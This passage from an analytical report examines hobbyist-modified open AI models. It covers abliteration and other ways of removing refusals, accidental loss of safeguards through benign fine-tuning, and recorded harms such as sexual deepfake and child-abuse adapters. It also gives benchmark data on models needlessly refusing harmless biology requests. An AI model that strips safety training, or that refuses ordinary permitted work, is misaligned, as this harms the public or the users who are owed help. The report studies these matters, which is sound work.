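where Cᵥ and Cₒ are the compliance rates of the variant and the original in percent, q is the share of answers that are correct and usable, and n is the share of those that the user couldn't easily get elsewhere. Suppose the rates are 80 and 20, three answers in ten are usable, and half of the usable ones are a short search away. The variant then gives 60 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9 additional pieces of real help, not 60. The values of q and n here are invented. Neither study measured them, and they could make the result almost anything between 0 and 60.

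The gap in compliance also applies only to users who would give up after the original model refused once. All but three of Sokhansanj's prompts were plain requests, with no attempt to persuade the model. Someone willing to rephrase a request several times would get an unmodified model to comply more than 19% of the time, so the variant helps that person less than the averages suggest.

### Effects on general ability

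Sokhansanj found little sign that removing refusals damages a model badly enough to make users choose between a capable model and a compliant one. Among the modified models' answers, 0.6% were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, while the unmodified models produced no errors. However, this test would catch only severe damage, and would miss, for example, a model that still wrote fluent sentences but had become worse at arithmetic.

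Standard ability tests can detect smaller changes. The popular abliterated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to medicine, compared with 84.4% for the original. The difference is about 90 answers out of some 14,000, which could be a small loss or chance. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is false, the copy scored 34.5%, compared with 40.3% for the original. That is 47 fewer correct answers out of 817, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

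One possible reason is that training the original model to refuse also taught it to contradict users who were mistaken, and the edit weakened both tendencies. Another is that the edit was careless. Its maker describes it as a crude proof of concept, so a more careful version might lose less.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tests for changes in judgement instead of knowledge. In the study, original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model made repeated market bets. The originals never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any difference was a side effect. The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also wrote longer justifications with fewer words expressing uncertainty.

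None of the versions showed any skill at the task. The abliterated ones appeared to do better only because the test's market conditions favored optimism. The study also rules out a loss of ability to follow instructions as the cause. It covers only two model families, so it can't show how general the effect is, but it undermines the commonly advertised claim that abliteration only removes refusals.

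These drawbacks are too small to put off someone who wants a story or a phishing email. They may matter more when a user relies on a variant for a long series of decisions, since a slight bias towards confident answers can affect every step.

### Accidental loss of refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose examples could undo safety training in models including Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

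In a 2024 study of abusive language, Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six official chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The share of prompts that drew abusive text rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of the six. It rose most in Google's Gemma 2B, from 1.1% to 8.8%, and hardly changed in Llama 2.

Their twelve community derivatives were less predictable. Of the ten not labelled uncensored, six produced more abusive text than the original and four produced less, though some differences were tiny. A fine-tune of Microsoft's Phi-3 with no stated aim of removing refusals reached 10.0%, up from 3.5%. The uncensored variant of Llama 2 had the same rate, while the uncensored variant of Gemma 2 had only 0.8%. A derivative's label was therefore a poor guide to how abusive its output was. These rates measure abusive text rather than compliance, and a model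 can be polite and still explain how to commit fraud.

#### Replications since 2025

Later studies have found the same loss in newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also makes safety test results less consistent, so a single good score is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much more detailed experiment in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. Most were adapters trained on 1,600 examples, which is a small job even for a hobbyist. They tested each fine-tune on 288 harmful requests and counted refusals as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

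Refusals weakened in 84 of the 138 modified models. The type of training data made a large difference. Among the adapters for the seven main models, 54 of the 63 trained on general or programming instructions crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of the 42 trained on school mathematics or medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, but with adapters trained on instructions it complied with 34% to 59%. One fine-tune of a Mistral model complied with 92%, although the original model had already complied with 24%.

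The 84 fine-tunes are 61% of the total, but that figure can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary fine-tunes on the hub have weakened refusals, because the researchers chose the data. The share would be much lower on a hub full of narrow classifiers and possibly higher on one full of general chat models. Cao and colleagues also cut answers off at 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, so they measured only whether a model began to help, not whether it completed the task.

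Compliance also varies by chance. When the researchers repeated the same training with a different random starting point, compliance typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. Two hobbyists who follow the same recipe can therefore publish models that refuse quite different numbers of requests, and they won't know this unless they test them.

#### Why refusals weaken

Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether these models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or had kept it and stopped acting on it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tunes. They measured how well it separated the requests by

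d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) ÷ pooled standard deviation

and divided each fine-tune's d′ by the original's. A result of 1 means that the separation is as clear as before.

The ratio at the end of the user's request stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 fine-tunes, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, it fell to a median of 0.38 in fine-tunes whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others. The models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it had less connection with what they did next. A probe shows only what a model's internal numbers contain, not which of them the model uses, so this is strong evidence that the models had not forgotten which requests are harmful, but weaker evidence for any other particular explanation of the weakened refusals.

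People who want to repair a modified model may not have to teach it again which requests are harmful. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that needs no further training, and *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tunes whose safeguards have weakened.

General damage from clumsy training doesn't seem to be the explanation either. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to summarise news in one sentence. Its summarising score improved by 8.2 points on a standard measure, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean also rose, by 4.5 points. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on instructions raised the Korean rate by 14.1 points, while random changes of the same size to the model's weights caused no detectable rise. An automatic safety classifier measured these rates, and the paper raises the question of how far such classifiers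 can be trusted.

#### Published fine-tunes

Laboratory fine-tunes are more controlled than the ones people upload. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several published medical models with their originals and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on its size. These mixed results look more like Hawkins and colleagues' results for community models than the near-uniform safety losses in their experiment with Dolly.

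Testing a random sample of the hub's fine-tunes would show how common the problem is, but nobody seems to have done this. *Safety Direction Adapter* comes fairly close. The researchers started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and narrowed them to about 1,300 by keyword. A language model then scored the documentation, and the researchers picked a handful from the best-documented models in each family. The paper acknowledges that this favours well-documented models. The final set also includes some models whose makers removed refusals on purpose, so its average wouldn't describe ordinary fine-tunes.

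Accidental loss of safeguards matters because ordinary fine-tunes far outnumber uncensored variants, but it probably adds little to deliberate misuse. A fraudster who wants a model that doesn't refuse can search for an uncensored variant by name and has no need to test ordinary fine-tunes. The people at risk are those who assume that the original model's safeguards are still there, since the name of an ordinary fine-tune doesn't warn them as an uncensored variant's does. For example, a school might install a model fine-tuned as a homework tutor, and a pupil might ask it about self-harm.

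### Removing dangerous material before training

Refusals are a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can alter. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. It added that safeguards had barely impeded its hacking tests of recent open-weight models. For hacking, an uncensored variant may add little to an original that seldom refuses.

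Some developers have therefore tried to control what a model learns in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main experiment of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

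The researchers then tried to restore the models' knowledge of biological threats by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it, whereas safeguards added after the main training had generally failed within a few dozen steps. If a hobbyist removed the refusals from one of these resistant models, it would no longer decline questions about biological threats but would still lack the knowledge to answer them.

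The experiment was limited to small models. Its questions served as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and didn't test whether anyone could make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example in web search results, which is a serious gap now that people commonly connect models to search tools. Filtering also can't help with models whose weights are already public.

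Moonshot, a Chinese developer, applied a similar idea to a much larger model. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. It then used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version trained with that material.

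| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor. Its score rose by 48 points with the cuts and would have risen by 57 without them. Someone who wanted the missing skill could also use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the released version. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three simulated networks, the released model performed comparably to one of Anthropic's strongest models of June 2026.

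The effect is likely to be smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in its later training, so the cuts probably left untouched much of what the base had already learned. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than making a pathogen overlaps with biology homework, and a developer can't remove the skill of finding bugs from a model it sells for that purpose.

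Moonshot's comparison also omits further training, the step that matters most for derivatives. O'Brien and colleagues tried hard to restore what they had removed, whereas both K3.1 Pro scores come from models that nobody had altered afterwards. Further training on hacking material might recover the lost 9.5 points quickly or hardly at all. The model has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which makes it too large for most hobbyists to test this.

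## Recorded harms from hobbyist derivatives

Laboratory tests show how a modified model responds to a researcher, but only recorded cases show that someone used one to hurt another person. Strong evidence would show that the tool was a hobbyist's derivative, that it contributed to the harm, and that the user had no easy substitute. Few cases meet this standard. Cases involving sexual images of real people come closest, because hobbyists publish adapters named after the people whose likenesses the adapters reproduce.

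### Adapters that imitate real people

Makers on Civitai, a hub for image and video models, can tag an upload "Celebrity" to mark it as meant to depict an identifiable person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models with this tag up to December 2024. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80% of them were adapters.

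Some of the people depicted were not well known. More than a thousand models had a tag that referred to Instagram, and one of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Downloads were also spread widely, so users evidently wanted likenesses of thousands of different people. The hundred most popular models had about 1.4 million downloads, or just under 10% of the total, whereas the top hundred models in Friedman's Hugging Face sample had more than half of that sample's downloads.

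The makers were a smaller group of 2,804 accounts. Half of them uploaded a single model, and one account uploaded 975. Tips from other users totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model, so few makers can have uploaded models for the tips.

Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open image model, to find out who the targets were. Of these, 2,083 imitated real people, and 96% of those imitated women. Only 197 of the 2,083 were on Hugging Face. Civitai later banned models of real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

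It is harder to say how many of these models people used to make sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Among the hand-labelled models, 257 (12%) also showed signs of a sexual purpose, usually because they imitated an adult performer. These shares are probably too low, since Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to hide a sexual purpose. But some users may have wanted only non-sexual pictures. The study counted models, so it can't show how many pictures people made or how many women they harmed.

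### From adapters to pictures

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post photographs of people and ask others to turn them into sexual images. Over 41 days in early 2026, the researchers identified 15,902 AI-made sexual images and 8,203 videos. Users also shared links to models, including 864 adapters that imitate a particular person and whose makers describe them as sexual. Nearly all of these adapters depicted female celebrities, 492 people in all.

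The total of 24,105 items is approximate. Software did most of the sorting, and it treated any sexual image that looked AI-generated as a picture of a real person, although some may show people who don't exist. The researchers checked 200 of the videos by eye, found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and then included all 8,203 videos in the total. The total is also not a count of victims, because one person can appear in many items.

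Ordinary people appeared in 56% of the items, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift away from celebrities, but much of the difference may come from the choice of site. The earlier research they discuss covered public model hubs, where makers prefer famous subjects, and a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. Still, there is clearly demand for pictures of ordinary people, which the board's users requested almost three times as often as pictures of celebrities.

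A commercial detector estimated which family of models had produced each item. It attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion models and 15% to Flux. It attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open video model from Alibaba. The detector can't distinguish an original model from its derivatives, so these figures don't directly show that anyone used a hobbyist derivative.

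There is good indirect evidence, however. Stable Diffusion models can produce sexual images without modification, but they depict named people poorly until someone tunes them further with an adapter that supplies the likeness. SDXL, the Stable Diffusion version for which hobbyists had shared the most adapters, accounted for 36% of the celebrity images but only 18% of the images of other people, for whom ready-made adapters seldom exist. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data. If the filter worked, most of the explicit Wan videos must have come from derivatives that restored what the filter removed.

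The celebrity adapters can be blamed for only part of what was posted, because the board's users could have made most of it without them. The same figures show that most of the items depicted people who weren't celebrities, and newer tools can work from a single photograph without an adapter for that person. Some of those tools are general sexual fine-tunes, also made by hobbyists, and others are commercial websites.

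*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also finds that Wan dominates sexual video. Wan accounted for 62% of search results for sexual video models on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models, compared with 41% of results for other video models. Among finished videos on Civitai, however, Wan was used for 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the rest, so its lead there mostly reflects its general popularity. The researchers use sexual content as a proxy for abuse, which is a rough measure because much of it may depict adults who do not exist.

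### Would another tool have served?

The best evidence that open image models made a difference comes from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 that April, kept it on its own servers and filtered requests and results. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights and a filter that users could easily switch off. Misuse spread quickly, though at first it was largely limited to celebrities. On this account, it reached private individuals after community developers added what the original model lacked: tools for personalising it, sexual fine-tunes and simple interfaces.

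The comparison is less favourable to closed models today. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 270,000 a day, while the 4chan board averaged fewer than 600 items a day. The figures aren't directly comparable, because "sexualised" covers more than explicit images and the board is one small outlet for what people make at home. Even so, a closed service with weak safeguards can evidently produce abusive images on a very large scale without hobbyists' help.

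Older research rarely compared the risk of open models with that of closed models or Photoshop. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had over 24 million visitors in September 2023. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) credits Graphika with showing that open models drove the growth of such services, but notes that it didn't make this comparison.

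Schools provide some of the clearest cases of harm to identifiable victims, but the models involved are usually unknown. In a Spanish case reported in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after boys had used "nudifying" apps on their photographs. Kamachee and colleagues describe hobbyist derivatives as a common component of such apps, but users have no reason to know which model an app runs on. If a derivative was used in this case, the app's operator might have used a different one had it been unavailable, and the boys might have found another app.

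### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child abuse in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts identified 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

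The trend in images is less steady than these figures suggest. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total of images and videos at 14% above the previous year's. That implies about 7,040 items in 2024, nearly all of them images. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of images fell by about a third in 2025 before rebounding in 2026, while the number of videos rose sharply in 2025. The counts depend partly on where analysts look, so they don't reliably show how much offenders produce. AI-generated items also remain a small share of the illegal material the IWF handles.

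The IWF has much more direct evidence of customised models than other investigators. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 downloadable models on one dark-web forum, including some that imitate identified victims of past abuse, child actors and other well-known children. The charity has also documented free adapters that offenders trained on images of a survivor it calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. Such a derivative is certainly involved in the harm, since its makers built it from records of her abuse and anyone with the file can produce more images of it.

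For these offenders, commercial services are a weak substitute for open models. The IWF calls open models their "tool of choice", because a model run at home has no moderation and leaves no record with a company. Its analysts have seen forum members warn one another against cloud services such as Grok, and some forums ban users who try them. An individual adapter is easier to replace than an open model, because a skilled offender could train another. But sharing an adapter exposes its victims to everyone who downloads it, including people who could never have made one.

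Some cases of AI-generated abuse imagery don't involve a derivative. Kamachee and colleagues mention a Europol operation in early 2025 that led to dozens of arrests linked to an online community for such material, but they don't identify the models its members used. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Those reports also cover grooming guides and nudification apps, and the totals don't separate closed models from open ones.

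### Nudification tools on Hugging Face

Most of the image adapters in these studies came from Civitai, but Hugging Face hosts some too. A June 2026 Transformer investigation, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, describes one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress, a senior judge and a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. The adapters require a separate model that people mainly use for pornography, which leaves little doubt about their purpose. They also violate Hugging Face's content policy.

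Transformer's investigation shows that these adapters were available and what they were for, but it doesn't show that anyone used them, and it gives no figures for downloads or for images made with them. One adapter targets Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress who spoke publicly in 2024 about seeing fake sexual images of herself, but nothing connects those images to this adapter.

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) comes closer to measuring use. The group, which audits online platforms, examined image-editing demonstrations that run on Hugging Face and created some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. About 6.7% of requests targeted a minor.

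These are requests, not finished images, and the group's summary doesn't establish that hobbyists had altered the models involved. In the group's other test, seven of nine models behind prominent demonstrations undressed an AI-generated person in response to a plain request, which suggests that hobbyists may not have needed to alter the models. If the developers' originals do the same, a derivative adds little for this purpose, and the larger problem is the original release and the lack of filters around it.

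### Text models

The recorded cases for text are much weaker. NPR describes its own examples as anecdotal. In one, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have consulted an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. NPR doesn't identify the model. The user could have used a downloaded variant or a website, or invented the story to impress the other members. NPR reports no attack or arrest, and nobody seems to have checked whether the answers were correct.

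Another example comes from Alice, the security company whose chief executive spoke to NPR. On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and someone recommended a tool that automates abliteration. This shows that criminals know about such tools, but not that the user tried the tool, made a call or took anyone's money. Rewording the request to the original model might also have worked.

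NPR also found accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. That isn't necessarily a harm, since the people depicted may be fictional. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models, and one member called the results frightening. Like the laboratory tests, the demonstration was evidence of what the models will output.

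Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, worries less about the information abliterated models provide than about the encouragement they give. Some respond to a violent plan with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further towards carrying it out. This is plausible, but the closest cases in NPR's report involve other models. According to NPR, people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence, and some parents accuse chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. These reports make the danger more credible, but also show that it doesn't require an uncensored variant.

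Sexual role-play about children is probably the best-documented harmful use of text models. Lin and colleagues found it among the services they had linked to uncensored open models. The IWF has separately found chatbots on the open web that invite users to act out the abuse of children, along with abuse images on the same services, but it doesn't say which models the chatbots run on. Because the generated text is itself the abusive material, unlike an answer about explosives, the model's contribution is clear whenever the model is known.

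### Grading the cases

The table lists the main cases, graded by the strength of the evidence. "Substitute" means any other tool, including the original model, that would have worked about as well.

| Case | Did someone use a hobbyist derivative? | Did it contribute to harm? | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity adapters on Civitai | Yes, judging by downloads | Probably, but nobody counted the images | Partly |
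| 4chan images of celebrities | Very likely for many | Yes, where used | Partly |
| 4chan images of ordinary people | Likely for Wan videos, unclear for images | Yes, where used | Often |
| Adapters of known child victims | Yes | Yes | Not a good one, except another adapter |
| Adapters of US political figures | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| Requests to Hugging Face demonstrations | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
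| Spanish school case | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| Pro-ISIS chat room | Claimed, model unidentified | No harm recorded | Unknown |
| Cybercrime forum | Recommended only | No harm recorded | Probably |
| Role-play services found by Lin and colleagues | Likely for some | Likely, where used | Often |

The last column is based mostly on judgement, because none of the sources record what a person did after failing to get a particular derivative. Only the adapters of known victims have a firm grade in every column.

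### Why local use rarely appears in the record

Developers can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so the evidence usually stays on the user's computer. Investigators also can't easily trace an image back to the model that made it. As *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, people who share AI-generated images rarely disclose how they made them.

Victims may not know that the images exist. Cui and colleagues found that pictures of ordinary people seldom left the thread where they first appeared, while pictures of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads. Ordinary people are therefore much less likely than celebrities to find the images and report them. The IWF adds that offenders keep models on offline devices and exchange them through encrypted networks that its analysts can't see.

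Victims who report an image can rarely say which tool made it. In the first half of 2026, a British service for under-18s received 420 reports involving sexual images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that ordinary editing software may have produced some of these images.

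Threat reports from closed-model companies have a different bias. When OpenAI or Anthropic describes a fraud ring or a hacking group, its evidence comes largely from accounts on its own service. If the group switches to an uncensored variant of an open model on its own computers, the company sees only that the accounts are inactive. These reports will therefore mostly describe closed-model misuse, even if criminals use open models just as often, so they can't be used to estimate how often criminals use each kind of model.

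Google and Microsoft also investigate attacks on their customers, and police forces that work with Europol can examine seized computers. These investigators have a better chance of finding a local model, but only if the attacker's software contacts one or the model file is still on a disk. They can't reliably tell from a phishing email which model wrote it.

Missing evidence doesn't justify assuming that many harms went unrecorded. Closed chatbots have far more users than uncensored variants, so they would probably appear in more cases even if investigators could see every case. Some of the recorded claims may also be false, since people in extremist chat rooms have reasons to exaggerate.

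### Images and text compared

There is firm evidence that hobbyist derivatives of image models have contributed to the sexual abuse of real people, including children, and that some of these derivatives exist for no other purpose. For text models, the cases from NPR show interest in uncensored models and claims of using them, but no completed crime traced to such a model.

Part of this contrast comes from what investigators can see. A fake nude image shows the victim's face, and an adapter often has the victim's name in its title, but a fraudulent email doesn't reveal which model wrote it or, in most cases, who prompted it.

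There are also reasons to expect that image derivatives really do cause more harm than text derivatives. A sexual image of a real person does harm as soon as someone makes and shares it, but a scammer using a text model still has to deceive a victim, and a bomber still has to obtain materials. Image derivatives also add abilities that the original models lack, such as reproducing a particular woman's likeness, while uncensoring a text model adds no new abilities.

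The absence of a traced case is stronger evidence against misuse for some crimes than for others. If a bomber planned an attack with a local model, police would probably seize the computer and might well find the model on it. Police seldom investigate fraud that thoroughly, so scammers could be using uncensored variants widely without anyone having recorded it.

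## Evidence of benefit

Evidence of benefit should meet the same standard as evidence of harm. It should show that someone used a hobbyist derivative, that it helped, and that no other tool would have worked about as well. Recorded cases of benefit are even rarer than recorded cases of harm, because a novelist who finishes a chapter with a local model has no reason to report it, and no charity or police force collects such stories. Most of the evidence therefore comes from download counts and tests.

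### Running models on ordinary computers

The average model downloaded in 2025 had 17 times as many parameters as in 2020, according to Longpre and colleagues. Home computers have not improved nearly as fast, so quantized copies are often the only way to run a recent model on one. Two of the ten most downloaded models released in the year to August 2025 were 4-bit copies of small official chat models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Together they accounted for 1.9% of downloads of models released that year. Each is less than a gigabyte, small enough for a phone.

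A small file is useful only if the model still works well. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, a study of AI help with software security, ran a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model in a 4-bit format. The compressed official model answered about 97% of questions about flaws in code in the required format, but that figure doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The researchers didn't test the uncompressed model, so the results don't show how much compression reduced accuracy.

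An online service can't replace a local model for people who have confidential records to protect, such as the Reddit forum member who used a model in therapy, or who work without an internet connection. Running a model at home makes privacy possible but doesn't guarantee it, since exposed servers have leaked their users' prompts. Repackagers supply most of the small copies, and these uses don't require an uncensored variant.

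### Specialised fine-tunes

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families to see whether the most popular ones were also the best. The test used 2,500 questions on general knowledge, reasoning, programming and school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Family | Average fine-tune, all questions | Best popular model, all questions | Best little-known fine-tune, all questions | Best popular model, maths | Best little-known fine-tune, maths |
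|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 40.6 | 80.7 |
| Llama 8B | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 83.2 | 96.0 |

The popular models are mostly the developers' own releases. In every family, some obscure fine-tune beat the popular models, but the average fine-tune was 11 to 18 points worse, and many were weak or broken. The rankings in the paper imply that about one fine-tune in twenty beat the best popular model in the larger Qwen family, and about one in five in the Mistral family.

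Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. With 2,500 questions, chance can shift a score by nearly a point, so the 0.8-point overall gain for Qwen 7B may be luck, especially as it is the best result among hundreds of models. A fine-tune may also do well because its maker trained it on the test questions, which are public. The Mistral gain is far too large to be chance, but anyone who wanted a model that was better at mathematics could have switched to the official Qwen 7B, which scored 89.7%. The Llama fine-tune is a better example of a real addition because it scored 96.0%, higher than any official model in the study.

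A good fine-tune benefits few people if users can't find it, and more than 90% of these hidden gems had no documentation of the skill they were good at. Kahana and colleagues propose a search that requires less testing. It gives every model a few questions, keeps the best hundred and tests those further. When it used an average of fifty questions per model, the search picked one that ranked, on average, among the top four in its family. A hub could run such a search, but an ordinary user is unlikely to test hundreds of models to gain a few points.

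Fine-tuning has also improved translation from smaller languages. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned an open model that translates 49 languages into English so that it could handle 132. On a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, its score rose from 22.6 to 39.7 for the original languages and from 3.6 to 19.1 for the new ones. A score of 19 still means a rough translation, and ordinary writing by native speakers could be harder to translate than the test sentences, which were themselves machine translations.

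There is less evidence for medicine and law. The study of medical fine-tunes for robotic health attendants measured safety, not medical skill. Some of Kahana and colleagues' general-knowledge questions cover medicine and law, but they are exam questions, not tasks from a doctor's or lawyer's work.

### Testing filters and simulating attackers

Moderation filters learn from examples of both safe and harmful text. A safety-tuned model often won't write harmful text, so Upadhayay and Behzadan used an abliterated Llama model to answer harmful prompts from two published test sets. A panel of automatic judges labelled the answers, and the researchers then trained a small filter on them and on examples from other collections.

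The filter classified 97.2% of 500 English test answers correctly, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger filter from Meta. But the test answers came from the same abliterated model and the same judges as much of the training data, which favoured the new filter. Its accuracy across all 132 languages was 70.4%. In seven languages other than English, it beat Meta's filter in four and lost to it in three. The training data came from mixed sources, so it is also unclear how much the abliterated model contributed to these results.

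Other teams have built filters without an uncensored model. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes an Arabic filter whose developers translated existing English examples with Google Translate because they expected chatbots to refuse the unsafe ones. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish filter whose developers generated short examples with one of OpenAI's commercial models, and filled in templates where the service's content filter blocked 90% of their requests. An uncensored model probably saves such teams time and gives them more varied examples. But they don't necessarily need somebody else's upload, since a group that can train a filter can usually alter a model too.

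The case for using modified models to simulate attackers rests on testimony. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that models without guardrails help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Both uses are plausible, but neither man cited a result, such as an attack that police prevented. This evidence is about as strong as the evidence that criminals use abliterated models for scam calls.

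### How often models refuse needlessly

Refusals are uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 English requests that real people had sent to a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3%, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and the Beam model 2.3%. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, so needless refusals were even rarer.

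However, the collection's creators had removed toxic prompts, which probably excluded much of the adult fiction that hobbyists complain about. Nobody appears to have measured how often current models refuse lawful fiction or role-play. Lin and colleagues' test doesn't measure this, because its adult-content prompts came from a set designed to be harmful.

Biology has much better data. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for help with protein design. The requests came in groups of three that differed mainly in the protein: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. Refusing a request about the ordinary human protein is almost always needless. The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse. The table shows some of the results from May 2026.

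| Model | Weights | Harmless requests refused | Plainly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Open | 2.6% | 48% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 0.4% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0% | 1.3% |

Except for Kimi, the open models in the table refused so few harmless requests that removing their refusals could hardly have helped a biologist. Llama and DeepSeek almost never refused, even when requests were harmful. Grok's results show that a model can reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. The researchers used the models through online services, so some refusals may have come from a filter outside the model, and Kimi might refuse less when someone runs its weights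 directly. All of these models are much larger than the ones most hobbyists run.

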